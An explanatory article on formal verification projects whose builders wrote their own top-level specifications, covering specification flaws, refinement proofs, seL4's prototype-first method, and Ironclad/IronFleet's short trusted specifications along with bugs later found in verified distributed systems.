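# Formal verification projects that wrote their own top-level specifications

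## Top-level specifications, and why these projects had to write their own

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a computer system (the *implementation*) does what a precise description (the *specification*) requires. Unlike testing, which checks only the runs someone tries, a proof covers every possible input and run.

The description has to be precise because a program's text alone does not establish what its author wanted. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factorial function written almost identically in Haskell and OCaml. For an input of 30, the Haskell version returns a 33-digit number and the OCaml version an 18-digit one. Both languages are working as designed. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap around when a result is too large, while Haskell's grow to fit the result. The OCaml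 function is wrong only if someone meant it to work for 30.

A *top-level specification* is the most abstract formal statement of what a system must do. Many verification projects can base theirs on a standard, a manual or a contract, but some of the best-known projects had no other document to justify theirs. The people who built the system also wrote the specification, then proved that the system met it. Outsiders can check the proof by machine, but they need some other reason to trust the specification.

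### A sorting routine, specified three times

A sorting routine is enough to show how a description goes wrong. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, start from a specification that many newcomers to verification write. It has a single condition on the output:

out[i] ≤ out[i+1], for every i with 0 ≤ i < |out| − 1

Requiring that no item in the output be larger than the one after it is not enough to specify sorting. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this condition, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to compare. So can a routine that receives [1, 6, 7, 2] and returns [1, 42, 100].

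The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input. Goldweber and colleagues write it as an equality of multisets, which are collections where repetitions count but order doesn't. If they used plain sets, a routine could turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] and still meet the specification. With both conditions, the only acceptable output for [1, 6, 7, 2] is [1, 2, 6, 7].

Suppose the author carelessly writes the second condition to require that the output equal the input as a *sequence*, including its order. The output must then be both in ascending order and identical to the input, which is possible only if the input was already sorted, so no sorting routine can meet this specification.

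A specification is *too weak* if it allows unwanted behaviour, even in a single possible implementation, and *too strong* if it forbids wanted behaviour. The second mistake is easier to notice, because a condition that no correct program can meet makes the proof fail, though Goldweber and colleagues point out that the developer may first waste time looking for faults in correct code. When a specification is too weak, the proof still passes, so nothing alerts the developer to the mistake. They cite a case from January 2022, when the company Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in a verified smart contract (a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain) that was already in use. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof would pass even with a buggy implementation, and manual inspection had missed this.

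A condition on the input can also spoil the sorting specification, and this flaw is harder to notice. If callers may pass only lists that are already in order, a routine that returns the list unchanged has a valid proof even though it does no sorting.

Some looseness is deliberate. A specification for sorting staff records by age might leave open which of two forty-year-olds comes first, so that the programmer can pick whichever order is quicker to produce. Engineers call such an open choice *non-determinism*. The formula looks the same whether the author left a choice open on purpose or by mistake, so a reader can tell which only by knowing what the author wanted.

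### From one routine to a running system

A sorting routine takes one input and returns one output, so its specification can be a condition relating the two. A database or an operating system's *kernel* (the part that runs with full control of the hardware) may run for months and has to keep information between operations. Engineers often specify such a system as an abstract state machine, which defines the states the system can be in and the steps it can take between them. They then prove *refinement*, which means that the abstract machine allows everything the real system can do.

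Take a small store that keeps values under names. In the specification, its state is a table, and writing a value changes one row. The implementation has no table. It keeps a log and appends a line for every write; to read a value, it searches backwards for the latest line with that name. The engineer links the two with a relation R, which holds between a log s and a table σ when, for every name, the latest line in s agrees with the row in σ. The empty log and the empty table have to satisfy R at the start. After that, each step has to preserve it:

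if R(s, σ) holds and the implementation can step from s to s′, then the specification has a matching step, with the same request and the same reply, from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

For a write, appending a line to the log matches changing a row in the table, and R guarantees that a read returns the same value from both. By induction, no run of the log-based store produces a reply that the table could not have produced. This form of argument is called *forward simulation*, and Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used it in *seL4* for the kernel of that name. In practice, proving the step condition usually also requires *invariants*, which are statements about the system's state that hold at every step. One invariant for the store might be that the log never contains half a line.

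A trick like the empty-list one works here too. A store that accepts requests but never replies passes the test just given, because it takes no step that the table forbids. Refinement in this plain form preserves *safety* properties, which state that nothing bad ever happens. Engineers who also want a *liveness* property, which states that something good eventually happens (here, a reply), have to state and prove it separately.

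Refinement proofs can be chained. If the C code refines a detailed design, and the design refines an abstract description, then the C code refines the abstract description, and a reader who wants to know what the system does can skip the detailed design. The top-level specification has nothing above it to refine, so the project must justify it some other way.

### What a proof leaves to trust

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means gathering reasons to believe that the specification describes what people want. According to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Barry Boehm distinguished them in 1984 with the questions "am I building the right product?" (validation) and "am I building the product right?" (verification). NASA requires its project managers to validate requirements so that the software will perform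 as intended in the customer's environment, which means finding out about customers and their circumstances.

Verification cannot prove that a top-level specification matches what people want, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and what people want is not a formal statement. The developers of seL4 warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Somebody could state formally what people want and prove that the specification meets it. This is often worth doing, but the new statement then becomes the top-level specification, and the same doubt applies to it. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that matching a specification to its developer's intent will always be a best-effort process.

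Klein and colleagues raise the objection that verification only moves bugs from the code into the specification. They accept its logic but argue that the move is worth making. When both are written in the same notation, their abstract specification is a third the size of the C code. It also uses simpler concepts, and whole classes of programming error cannot occur in it. Their argument seems right in that errors are easier to find in such a specification, but somebody still has to look for them.

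The specification is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other parts of this base, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the hardware, and the good behaviour of any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The base also includes the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the program that checked the proof. The developers advise anyone concerned about these assumptions to consider the code and the hardware first.

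More proof can remove most of the items on this list. In 2009 Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, was correct. The seL4 developers have since verified the compiler's output for several types of processor, so on those the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base. They think the assembly and start-up code could also be verified. Proof cannot remove two things. One is some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a verified kernel as easily as in any other. The other is the top-level specification.

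### The tools

Isabelle, Rocq and Lean recur in these projects. All three are proof assistants, programs in which a person works out a proof and the computer checks every step. The most widespread form of Isabelle, Isabelle/HOL, uses higher-order logic. Much of the literature calls Rocq by its former name, Coq, because its developers completed the name change only with Rocq 9.0, in March 2025. Lean is also a programming language. Its small core program checks each finished proof, so a bug in the tools that search for proofs cannot let an invalid proof through.

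Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write specifications next to their code, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. Goldweber and colleagues wrote their sorting specifications in Dafny.

Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, describes it in *A High-Level View of TLA+* as a language for modelling software above the code level, so engineers can use it before any code exists. Most engineers pair it with a *model checker*, which automatically searches all reachable states of a finite model for one that violates a stated property. Users usually call their models specifications, so a TLA+ specification may have no accompanying proof or program.

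### With and without an outside document

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, did have existing documents to draw on for its specification. Its central theorem is that the compiled program behaves in one of the ways the source program could have behaved. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, its definition of what a C program can do precisely formalizes parts of the ISO C standard, and its definition of what the machine instructions do formalizes parts of the processors' reference manuals. If CompCert's developers had defined + as subtraction, anyone could have used the standard to show them the mistake without asking what they intended.

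Such a document does not guarantee that the formal version is correct. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, count the models of the source and target languages among the places where an error could lead to incorrect code. Goldweber and colleagues mention two bugs that earlier researchers found in CompCert and attributed to under-specification. But when two people disagree about a line of the specification, they can consult the document.

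The projects that wrote their own specifications had no existing one to work from, for different reasons. The seL4 team was designing a new kernel interface. Older kernels had influenced it, but no manual defined what the new system calls should do. The Microsoft researchers behind IronFleet built new distributed services, which are programs spread over several machines that have to act as one, and no standard described those services. Engineers at Amazon Web Services were working on large internal designs that nobody outside their teams knew well enough to describe. Amazon's customers were also using its policy language, which states who may use which resource, long before anyone formalised it, so the running code ultimately determined what a policy meant.

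The last case differs slightly from the others because the system already existed and had users who relied on it. Anyone could show that a specification was wrong by comparing it with what the system does. A team designing a new kernel can't make that comparison until it builds something that runs.

### Eight answers to the question of trust

Verification projects have given, or could give, at least eight reasons for trusting a specification written by the system's builders. The reasons are compatible, and several projects rely on more than one.

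- The specification describes a design that people had already run, as a working prototype (seL4).
- It is short enough for a sceptical outsider to read in full (IronFleet and its predecessor, Ironclad).
- It supports further theorems, about security for example, that a badly wrong specification would probably not support (CertiKOS, a verified kernel from Yale, and seL4 again).
- The engineers who know the design wrote it as a model, and a model checker searched that model for states they had not foreseen (TLA+ at Amazon Web Services).
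- It restates promises that the company makes to its customers (Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft cloud database).
- It is a *reference model*, a short and simple program that engineers can run on the same inputs as the real system to compare the outputs (ShardStore, a storage system at Amazon, and Cedar, a newer Amazon language for access rules).
- It matches the deployed system, which counts as right wherever the two disagree (the access policies of Amazon Web Services).
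- An independent evaluator has examined it under published rules (Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products).

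## Prototype first, specification second: seL4

A *microkernel* is a kernel cut down to the few services that need full control of the hardware. Everything else, including device drivers, runs on top of it as ordinary programs. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales designed the seL4 microkernel in the 2000s. By 2009 they had proved that its C code refines an abstract specification they had written themselves. Their case for trusting that specification is largely that they first built a design that could run real programs and specified it afterwards.

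seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels. Earlier L4 kernels gave little help with controlling which programs may communicate, or how much memory the kernel itself uses. The seL4 team wanted to control both through *capabilities*, which are tokens that a program must hold before it can act on an object such as a block of memory. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, in *Experience Report*, explain that this required a programming interface quite unlike the earlier ones, with many possible designs to explore.

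### Neither C first nor paper first

Klein and colleagues thought it too risky to start by writing the kernel in C while the design was uncertain, because they would have spent much of their time on rewrites and on debugging hardware-specific code. Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues add in *Kernel Development for High Assurance* that it is hard to derive a specification from finished code, because low-level code is a poor guide to the intended behaviour, especially as it may contain bugs. Such a specification also arrives too late to help with the design.

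Designing on paper had its own problems. A description in English is easy to write but often ambiguous and incomplete. A formal one removes the ambiguity but can hide details that kernel developers care about. Elphinstone and colleagues give the example of whether a data type fits in four bytes or needs five, which makes little difference to a formal model but can greatly affect the kernel's speed. It is also hard to judge how usable a microkernel's interface is before building a system on it.

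The project's two teams were used to different ways of working. Kernel designers usually work from the hardware up and will change an interface if it turns out to be slow. Proof engineers prefer to start with a simple model and add detail later. *Technical Information*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists what the project wanted from a common method. The specification had to be precise and easy to formalise, but also detailed enough to convince people that a fast kernel was possible. People had to be able to try building larger systems on it, and kernel programmers without training in formal methods had to be able to use it.

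The teams settled on a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language in which changes to memory must appear explicitly in the code. *Running the Manual* (Derrin, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2006), written early in the project, describes the approach. The designers combined code and explanation in one set of files, which produced both the reference manual and the running kernel. This guaranteed that the two agreed, although Elphinstone and colleagues admit that it was hard to keep implementation details from cluttering the manual.

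The team chose Haskell partly because the university taught it in its introductory programming course at the time. Designers with little Haskell experience were comfortable with it within a month. Klein and colleagues thought it mattered more that the kernel designers, not the proof engineers, designed the kernel. The proof engineers believed that on their own they would have produced a "much more elegant, but much more useless microkernel".

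### From the prototype to the proofs

The designers connected the prototype to a hardware simulator. The simulator executed the ordinary instructions of a compiled program until the program made a system call (a request to the kernel) or caused a fault. Where a real processor would then hand control to the kernel, the simulator called the Haskell prototype. The prototype computed the result and updated the simulated registers and memory, and the program continued as it would on real hardware.

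This let the team run part of Iguana, an operating system for embedded devices, on the new design before seL4 ran on any real machine. The trials led to changes in the design. For example, developers trying to build a higher-level system on the prototype found that an atomic swap operation on one kind of kernel object would make their work much simpler, and the designers added it within hours. A review of a paper specification might have missed the gap, since the design was consistent without the operation.

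Meanwhile, the proof engineers translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL, at first by hand and later with an automatic translator. The designers had to keep to a subset of Haskell that the translator could handle, so they routinely discussed in design meetings how to formalise their ideas. Isabelle/HOL also requires a proof that every function terminates, which exposed a rare case in which sending a message, supposedly a constant-time operation, could take unbounded time.

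The translated prototype became the *executable specification*, which fixes the kernel's algorithms and data structures. When the design had begun to stabilise, the proof engineers wrote seL4's top-level specification, the *abstract specification*, by hand. It defines the effect of every operation that user programs can request, down to the binary format of the arguments and the errors the kernel reports. It describes the kernel's internal state with sets, lists, trees and functions, and omits the pointers and queues that make the real kernel fast.

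The team also wrote the C code by hand, following the structure of the prototype. They couldn't ship the prototype because Haskell programs need a runtime system much bigger than seL4. The runtime's automatic memory management also makes it unsuitable for real-time use. Translating the prototype into C automatically would have removed most of their opportunities to tune the code. Their first C version took three weeks to write and ran about three times slower than comparable L4 kernels, but a round of optimisation made it competitive.

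Two refinement proofs connect the three descriptions. The *design proof* shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the *C proof* shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Together they show that the C code refines the abstract specification. Klein and colleagues point out that nobody has to trust the translation from Haskell into Isabelle or the hand translation into C, because the final theorem concerns only the C code and the abstract specification.

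Klein and colleagues give the following sizes and efforts.

| Description | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | about 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines of Haskell | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated | 3 person-months to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 lines, or 15,000 once in Isabelle | about 2 person-months |

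The proofs took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Writing the top-level specification took less than 2 per cent of the whole effort. That figure slightly understates the work of specification, since most of the thinking about what the kernel should do had gone into the prototype.

### The scheduler at two levels of detail

The scheduler shows how the abstract and executable specifications differ. Its job is to choose which *thread* (a sequence of instructions that the kernel can start and stop independently) runs next. If no thread has work to do, a special idle thread runs. The abstract specification allows any choice that satisfies

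next thread ∈ {t : t is runnable} ∪ {idle}

and has no notion of one thread being more urgent than another. In the prototype, each priority level has its own queue, and the scheduler works as follows:

1. Start with the queue for the highest priority.
2. Go through its threads in order. Switch to the first one that is runnable, and remove any that are not.
3. If the queue has no runnable thread, move to the next priority down.
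4. If every queue fails, switch to the idle thread.

For the design proof, the engineers had to show that this search always chooses a thread that the abstract specification allows. The queues duplicate information that the kernel stores with each thread, so the engineers also had to prove that the two copies stay consistent.

The team deliberately left the scheduling policy open in the abstract specification so that later versions of the kernel could use a different one. As a result, a kernel that always ran the idle thread, and so did no useful work, would satisfy this part of the specification. To find out whether urgent threads run first, readers have to consult the executable specification, which the C code also refines.

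Filling in such choices later took a lot of work. The team eventually wanted to prove a confidentiality theorem, which required an abstract specification with no open choices that users could observe. Writing the original specification had taken 4 person-months, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that making it deterministic and updating the proofs took 18.5.

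The two specifications differ more in how they record which capabilities derive from which others. The kernel keeps this record so that revoking a capability can also remove its descendants. In the abstract specification, the record is a function from each capability's location to its parent's. In the executable specification, it is a doubly linked list that stores the tree in a particular order, and a capability's depth in the tree can be found only by comparing neighbouring entries. The proof engineers found it particularly challenging to relate the two representations.

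### What the design proof changed

The design proof took about 8 person-years. It led to some 300 changes in the abstract (top-level) specification, roughly one for every 16 lines, and some 200 in the executable specification.

The engineers made many of these changes for convenience rather than to correct errors. They rearranged functions so that the two levels matched more closely, and added checks that made a property easier to prove. The team's two 2009 papers, both by Klein and colleagues, differ slightly on the proportions. *seL4* reports that about half the changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, while the *Experience Report* puts genuine bugs and design defects at less than half. A chart in the 2014 paper shows 250 bugs and 250 changes for convenience, which looks like the earlier "about 50%" turned into numbers rather than a new count.

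The discrepancy is small. More importantly, all three papers count the defects in the two specifications together, so the number of errors in the top-level specification remains uncertain.

Cock, Klein and Sewell reported in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (2008) that the design proof had by then led to over 100 changes at each level. Most of the actual bugs were typos or copy-and-paste errors. The abstract specification had far more of these than the executable one, because Isabelle had checked its types but nobody could run it. An earlier count by Elphinstone and colleagues fits this explanation, with 109 changes to the abstract specification and 37 to the Haskell code.

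This weakens the argument from the prototype somewhat. People had run the Haskell program, but the top-level specification was a separate text, written by people who had not designed the kernel. Running the prototype supports the specification only because the design proof connects the two, and wherever they disagreed, somebody had to decide which was wrong.

Cock and colleagues also found about ten conceptual problems that could have led to crashes or security exploits, and they add that most of the typing mistakes could have done the same. Typical problems were missing checks on the arguments that user programs supply, and assumptions about the kernel's state that did not always hold. In one case from the 2007 paper, a function for moving a capability accepted the same arguments as the function for copying one, but some arguments that were safe for copying led to security violations when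 used for moving. Another function, which deleted objects recursively, misbehaved when pointers formed a circle.

The engineers found many defects by talking to the designers. When a proof needed a new invariant, the two teams discussed whether it held and why. According to Cock and colleagues, the designers usually knew the invariants precisely and relied on them when optimising the kernel. Even so, the teams found a number of the security problems in these conversations, which would not have happened without the proof.

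### The C proof and the cost of later changes

The C proof uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and work on another processor. Most were typos, misreadings of the executable specification or changes a programmer had forgotten to apply. None was a flaw in an algorithm, which Klein and colleagues credit to the design proof.

The C proof also led to 78 changes in the two specifications. The team made 44 of them to simplify the proof. The other 34 added limits of the real kernel that its users ought to know about, such as the largest identifier a virtual address space can have. The team had not included these limits during years of work on the prototype and the design proof.

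To allow certain optimisations in the code, the team changed the visible behaviour in both specifications, including the order in which the kernel checks a call's arguments. That order determines which error a program receives when several arguments are wrong. If an outside standard had fixed the order, the C code would have violated it, but the team controlled both the code and the specifications and could change either. Changing the specifications is reasonable for a new kernel with few users, but it means the proof does not show that the C code met a target fixed in advance.

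Once the proofs existed, the effort a change required depended mostly on how many invariants it affected. Klein and colleagues describe a new system call that combined a short sequence of existing ones and took a day to design and implement, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took between 1.5 and 2 person-years to verify. A single-use capability for replying to a message affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke basic assumptions about how capabilities are created and destroyed, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

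Cock and colleagues suspected that verification effort had grown with the square of the kernel's size, because almost every feature of a microkernel relies on properties of the others. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) similarly says that proof size grows with the square of specification size. It therefore criticises papers that rank verified systems by lines of proof per line of code, a measure that makes seL4 look inefficient because its specification is detailed.

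The effort that late changes take is a good argument for the prototype. A mistake in the design of a system call might take hours to fix while the call exists only in Haskell, but after the proofs, a fix can take a year if it disturbs enough invariants.

### What running the prototype could not show

Klein and colleagues concede that the abstract specification took its structure from the prototype. They used the similarity to make the design proof easier, and think it probably made the specification more concrete. The two descriptions are therefore not independent. If the designers had misjudged what a system call should do, the prototype would have contained the mistake, the proof engineers might well have copied it into the specification, and the design proof would still have succeeded.

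Only someone trying to use the kernel could have noticed, and most of the early users were close to the project. Iguana was NICTA's own operating system, and the student projects that used the C version were also internal. These users gave the team real experience of building on the interface, but they were a small and friendly group.

The team does not claim that the proof fills this gap. Klein and colleagues argue that errors are easier to find in a short specification than in C. They add that if the specification is too detailed for some question, one can write a more abstract description that covers only the relevant aspects. The team wrote such a description for access control and later connected it to the kernel by proof.

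Such a description helps when someone can state the desired property briefly, as with access control. It helps less in judging whether thousands of lines describing individual system calls match what programmers expect. Klein and colleagues claim only that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and that people must still examine the specification and the assumptions.

The specification could also be defective in a purely logical way. If it contradicted itself, or if its conditions were impossible to meet, the proofs might succeed without meaning anything. A user of the seL4 forum raised this worry in *How do you keep from introducing tautologies into the specification?*, and a member of the project described several safeguards:

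- Isabelle checks each definition before accepting it, so a definition cannot introduce a contradiction.
- The team uses axioms, which Isabelle accepts without proof, almost exclusively for the interface to the hardware, and reviews them by hand.
- The team has proved that at least one state satisfies all the invariants. If none did, it would be trivially true that every system call preserves them.
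- The refinement proofs require a matching run of the abstract specification for every run of the C code, so they would fail if the specification allowed no runs at all.

These are good defences against a vacuous specification, but not against one that is merely too weak. The proofs also do not cover the start-up code. According to the forum answer, the team had checked by hand, but not proved, that this code leaves the kernel in a valid state.

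### Keeping the specification current

In 2007 Elphinstone and colleagues noted that the finished proofs would make the Haskell prototype redundant, though they expected it to remain useful for trying out new features. The project still maintains it. The guide to seL4's proof repository describes a Haskell model that developers keep in sync with the C code, and a tool still generates most of the executable specification.

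For example, in July 2025 the developers were adding a new kind of capability, SGISignalCap, to the kernel's interface. According to the history of the seL4 specifications, on 7 July they updated the abstract specification, the Haskell model, the executable specification and a separate description of how a system distributes its capabilities for this change. On the same day Gerwin Klein corrected a constant in the machine interface that these specifications share. The constant had the wrong value for one generation of Arm interrupt controllers. This had broken the C proof on those platforms, which exposed the error on the specification side.

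In the 2000s, when the team was exploring a new design, the prototype came first. Now the developers update all the descriptions together, and a new feature has to fit the existing invariants.

According to the conference abstracts published by seL4 (2026), much of the current work extends the proofs to cover more of what modern hardware does. Engineers at Proofcraft, where Klein now works on the specifications, recently extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. They had to account for virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches threads. Researchers at the University of New South Wales are trying to prove that programs cannot learn about each other through timing. Their earlier approach broke the existing correctness proofs in many places, and they had to rethink it to remove the main cause.

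Other researchers want to use the abstract specification as a foundation for verifying programs that run on the kernel. Sewell's *Splitting transitions in the seL4 Specification* proposes dividing the specification's large steps into smaller ones for this purpose. He says in his slides that he doesn't know when the work will be finished.

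## A specification short enough to read: Ironclad and IronFleet

seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, which is a lot to ask a doubtful outsider to read. A group at Microsoft Research tried to make such reading practical in two projects, Ironclad (2014) and IronFleet (2015). The group argued that a user has to trust only a few files, which state what the system should do and what it relies on. If those files are short and clear, a sceptic can read them and judge whether they describe the right system. The code and the proof can be any length, since a computer checks them.

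The people who tried seL4's prototype were mostly close to the project, whereas anyone with a copy of a specification can read it. According to Microsoft's *Ironclad*, the specifications, code, proofs and tools for both Ironclad and IronFleet are on GitHub.

### Ironclad's trusted files

Someone who sends private data to a server normally has to trust all the software running on it. In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014) aimed to remove that need by verifying the full stack: a kernel, drivers, system and cryptographic libraries, and four applications. The applications were a notary that records the order of documents, a service that protects stored passwords, a trusted counter for several users, and a database that adds noise to its answers to protect the people whose records it holds. According to Microsoft, every instruction the remote machine executes conforms to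 an abstract specification of the application's behaviour.

A proof about every instruction needs a description of what the instructions do, so the trusted files covered the hardware and the cryptographic and networking standards as well as the applications. As with CompCert, a reader can consult an outside document for some of these parts. A published standard defines SHA, an algorithm the cryptographic library uses to turn a file into a short fingerprint, but no such document defines the notary.

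The amount a sceptic has to read also depends on where the proof stops. The Ironclad team compiled Dafny programs into assembly code that a tool could verify, so a sceptic has to check a description of the processor but doesn't have to trust the Dafny compiler or Windows. The IronFleet team used the ordinary Dafny compiler and ran the result on Windows, which leaves a sceptic with less to read but much more software to trust.

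### A lock in three layers

Many bugs in distributed systems appear only when messages arrive in an unlucky order or a machine fails at a bad moment. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified two distributed systems. IronRSL runs copies of a program on several machines so the service survives if some fail. It uses Paxos, a protocol machines use to agree on the order of requests. IronKV stores values under names and spreads them over several machines to handle more requests.

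Both specifications describe a single machine. IronKV has to behave like one table. IronRSL has to be *linearizable*, which means that operations on the replicated system appear to happen one at a time, each between its request and its reply. Hawblitzel and colleagues express this by requiring IronRSL to produce the same outputs as one machine that runs the program sequentially. The specifications are short because they leave out the things that make the systems difficult to build (lost messages, failed machines, reaching agreement), which users don't want to see.

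The protocol layer, which sits below the specification, describes what each machine, or *host*, may do and which messages it sends. It ignores practical matters such as the largest number that fits in a machine word. The lowest layer is the code each host runs. All three are written in Dafny, and the team proved that the code refines the protocol and the protocol refines the specification.

Their small teaching example is a lock that hosts pass to one another. The state in its specification is a history H, which lists the hosts that have held the lock, in order. Positions in the list start at 0, and each position is called an *epoch*. Three predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false, make up the specification:

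- SpecInit(H) is true if H contains exactly one entry and that entry is a valid host.
- SpecNext(H, H′) is true if H′ = H + [h] for some valid host h.
- SpecRelation(I, H), where I is a state of the real system, is true if sender(p) = H[epoch(p)] for every lock message p that any host has sent in I.

A lock message is how a host announces that it has the lock. Suppose there are three hosts, A, B and C, and A starts with the lock:

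1. The history is [A], which satisfies SpecInit.
2. A gives up the lock and sends B a transfer message numbered 1. Nobody has announced a new holder yet, so the history is still [A].
3. B accepts the transfer and sends a lock message for epoch 1. The history becomes [A, B], and SpecNext allows this because B is a valid host.
4. SpecRelation requires the sender of the lock message for epoch 1 to be H[1], which is B.

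If C had also sent a lock message for epoch 1, SpecRelation would require H[1] to be both B and C. No history can satisfy that, so the proof would fail for any system that allowed both messages.

The protocol layer has no history. Each host records only whether it holds the lock and an epoch number. A host that holds the lock can grant it by sending a transfer message with the next epoch number, and a host can accept the lock when such a message arrives. To connect the two layers, the engineers define a function that computes a history from the state of all the hosts and messages. As with the log-based store, they then check the start against SpecInit and every step against SpecNext. This needs the invariant that either exactly one host holds the lock or exactly one transfer message is on its way.

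A second proof connects the code to the protocol. Among other things, it shows that when one host turns a data structure into bytes and sends it, the receiving host reconstructs the same structure. Together, the two proofs give a history for every state of the real system, and the final theorem establishes that SpecRelation holds between each state and its history. SpecRelation mentions only messages because Hawblitzel and colleagues want specifications to constrain what outsiders can observe and leave the rest to the implementer.

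Hawblitzel and colleagues say that a sceptic can easily conclude from this specification that two hosts never hold the lock at once. Strictly, the three predicates guarantee one holder *per epoch*. They do not restrict when a host may send its message, so A could announce epoch 0 again after B had taken over without violating any of them. That is dangerous unless everyone who receives a lock message compares epoch numbers. Even with a specification of a few lines, the reader has to work out what "holding the lock" means.

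The predicates also allow A to keep the lock forever. The team therefore adds a separate liveness property, which says that at any moment, every host will hold the lock at some later time. A liveness condition can conflict with the rest of a specification, for instance by requiring a host to grant a lock that it doesn't have. Hawblitzel and colleagues note that their method rules out such conflicts, because a verified implementation shows that some program can meet all the conditions.

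### How much there is to read

IronRSL's high-level specification is 85 lines long and IronKV's is 34. IronKV's describes a table that starts empty. A Set step stores a value under a name or removes the name. A Get step returns the value stored under a name, or reports that there is none, and leaves the table unchanged. These rules do not mention clients, so on their own they would let the table change without a request. The part of the specification that relates the table to messages has to link steps to requests.

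The two short specifications are therefore only part of what a sceptic has to read. Hawblitzel and colleagues count 1,400 lines of specification in all, compared with 5,114 lines of executable code and 39,253 lines of proof.

| Trusted specification | Lines |
|---|---|
| IronRSL, high-level specification | 85 |
| IronKV, high-level specification | 34 |
| Refinement, both systems | 71 |
| Liveness, both systems | 265 |
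| Definitions of temporal logic (terms such as "eventually") | 208 |
| Interface to the network and operating system | 591 |
| Shared libraries | 134 |
| Implementation layer, both systems | 12 |

The high-level specifications make up less than 9 per cent of the total. The largest item describes how the network and the operating system behave, and a mistake there could undermine the theorem just as much as one in the high-level specifications. Still, a specialist could read 1,400 lines in an afternoon or a few days, while the proof would take much longer.

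The sceptic also has to accept several things outside these lines:

- The main loop that runs on each host is unverified, though it is only a few lines long. The reader also has to check the statement of the final theorem, but not its proof.
- The network may delay, drop or duplicate packets, but it must not alter them or falsify their senders' addresses.
- The Dafny verifier and compiler, Microsoft's .NET compiler and runtime, Windows and the hardware must all work correctly.
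- The proofs treat each host's step as if it happened all at once, although in reality the hosts' operations overlap. An argument on paper justified this in 2015, and Dafny checked only the condition that the argument needs, which is roughly that a host finishes receiving before it starts sending.
- The liveness theorems assume more, for example that enough of IronRSL's hosts keep running without exhausting their memory and that messages between them eventually arrive on time.

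Developing the method and the two systems took about 3.7 person-years. Both systems worked the first time the team ran them, except for unverified components such as the test client.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Two years later, outsiders read the files. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronRSL and two systems that other groups had verified in Rocq: Verdi, which replicates a program using the Raft protocol, and Chapar, a key-value store.

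The researchers searched the source code, specifications and documentation for assumptions that might be false, then wrote tests to check them. They also ran the servers while a tool interfered with the network and the file system by duplicating packets or stopping a disk write halfway. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. The study did not cover the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers.

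They found 16 bugs. Most were in what they call the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in connecting code could make a server crash or hang, and some also lost or corrupted data. Verdi's server saved its state to disk every 1,000 events, but it erased the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two operations destroyed both. The proof of Chapar's algorithm was valid but assumed a reliable network, and the connecting code used a type of packet that the network may drop or duplicate. If a second copy of an old write arrived late, the server applied it again and overwrote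 a newer value.

One bug came from verified code, in a Verdi function that calls itself once for each log entry that another server is missing. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls overflowed the stack and crashed the leading server. The proof did not model the stack, so the crash could not violate the specification.

IronFleet had no bugs in its connecting code and had the fewest unverified components. Its three tool bugs are more troubling for anyone who wants to check the project independently. The program that managed the verification read only the first message from Dafny, ignored a second one saying that the prover had crashed, and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. The published package also contained a prover that could not start, because some of its libraries were for the wrong type of processor. Someone could therefore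 have read the whole specification, run the check, and seen it reported as successful when the prover had never run. A separate bug caused Dafny to report no errors if the user interrupted a check on Linux or macOS.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes from a course on these systems, rightly cautions that there might still be some.

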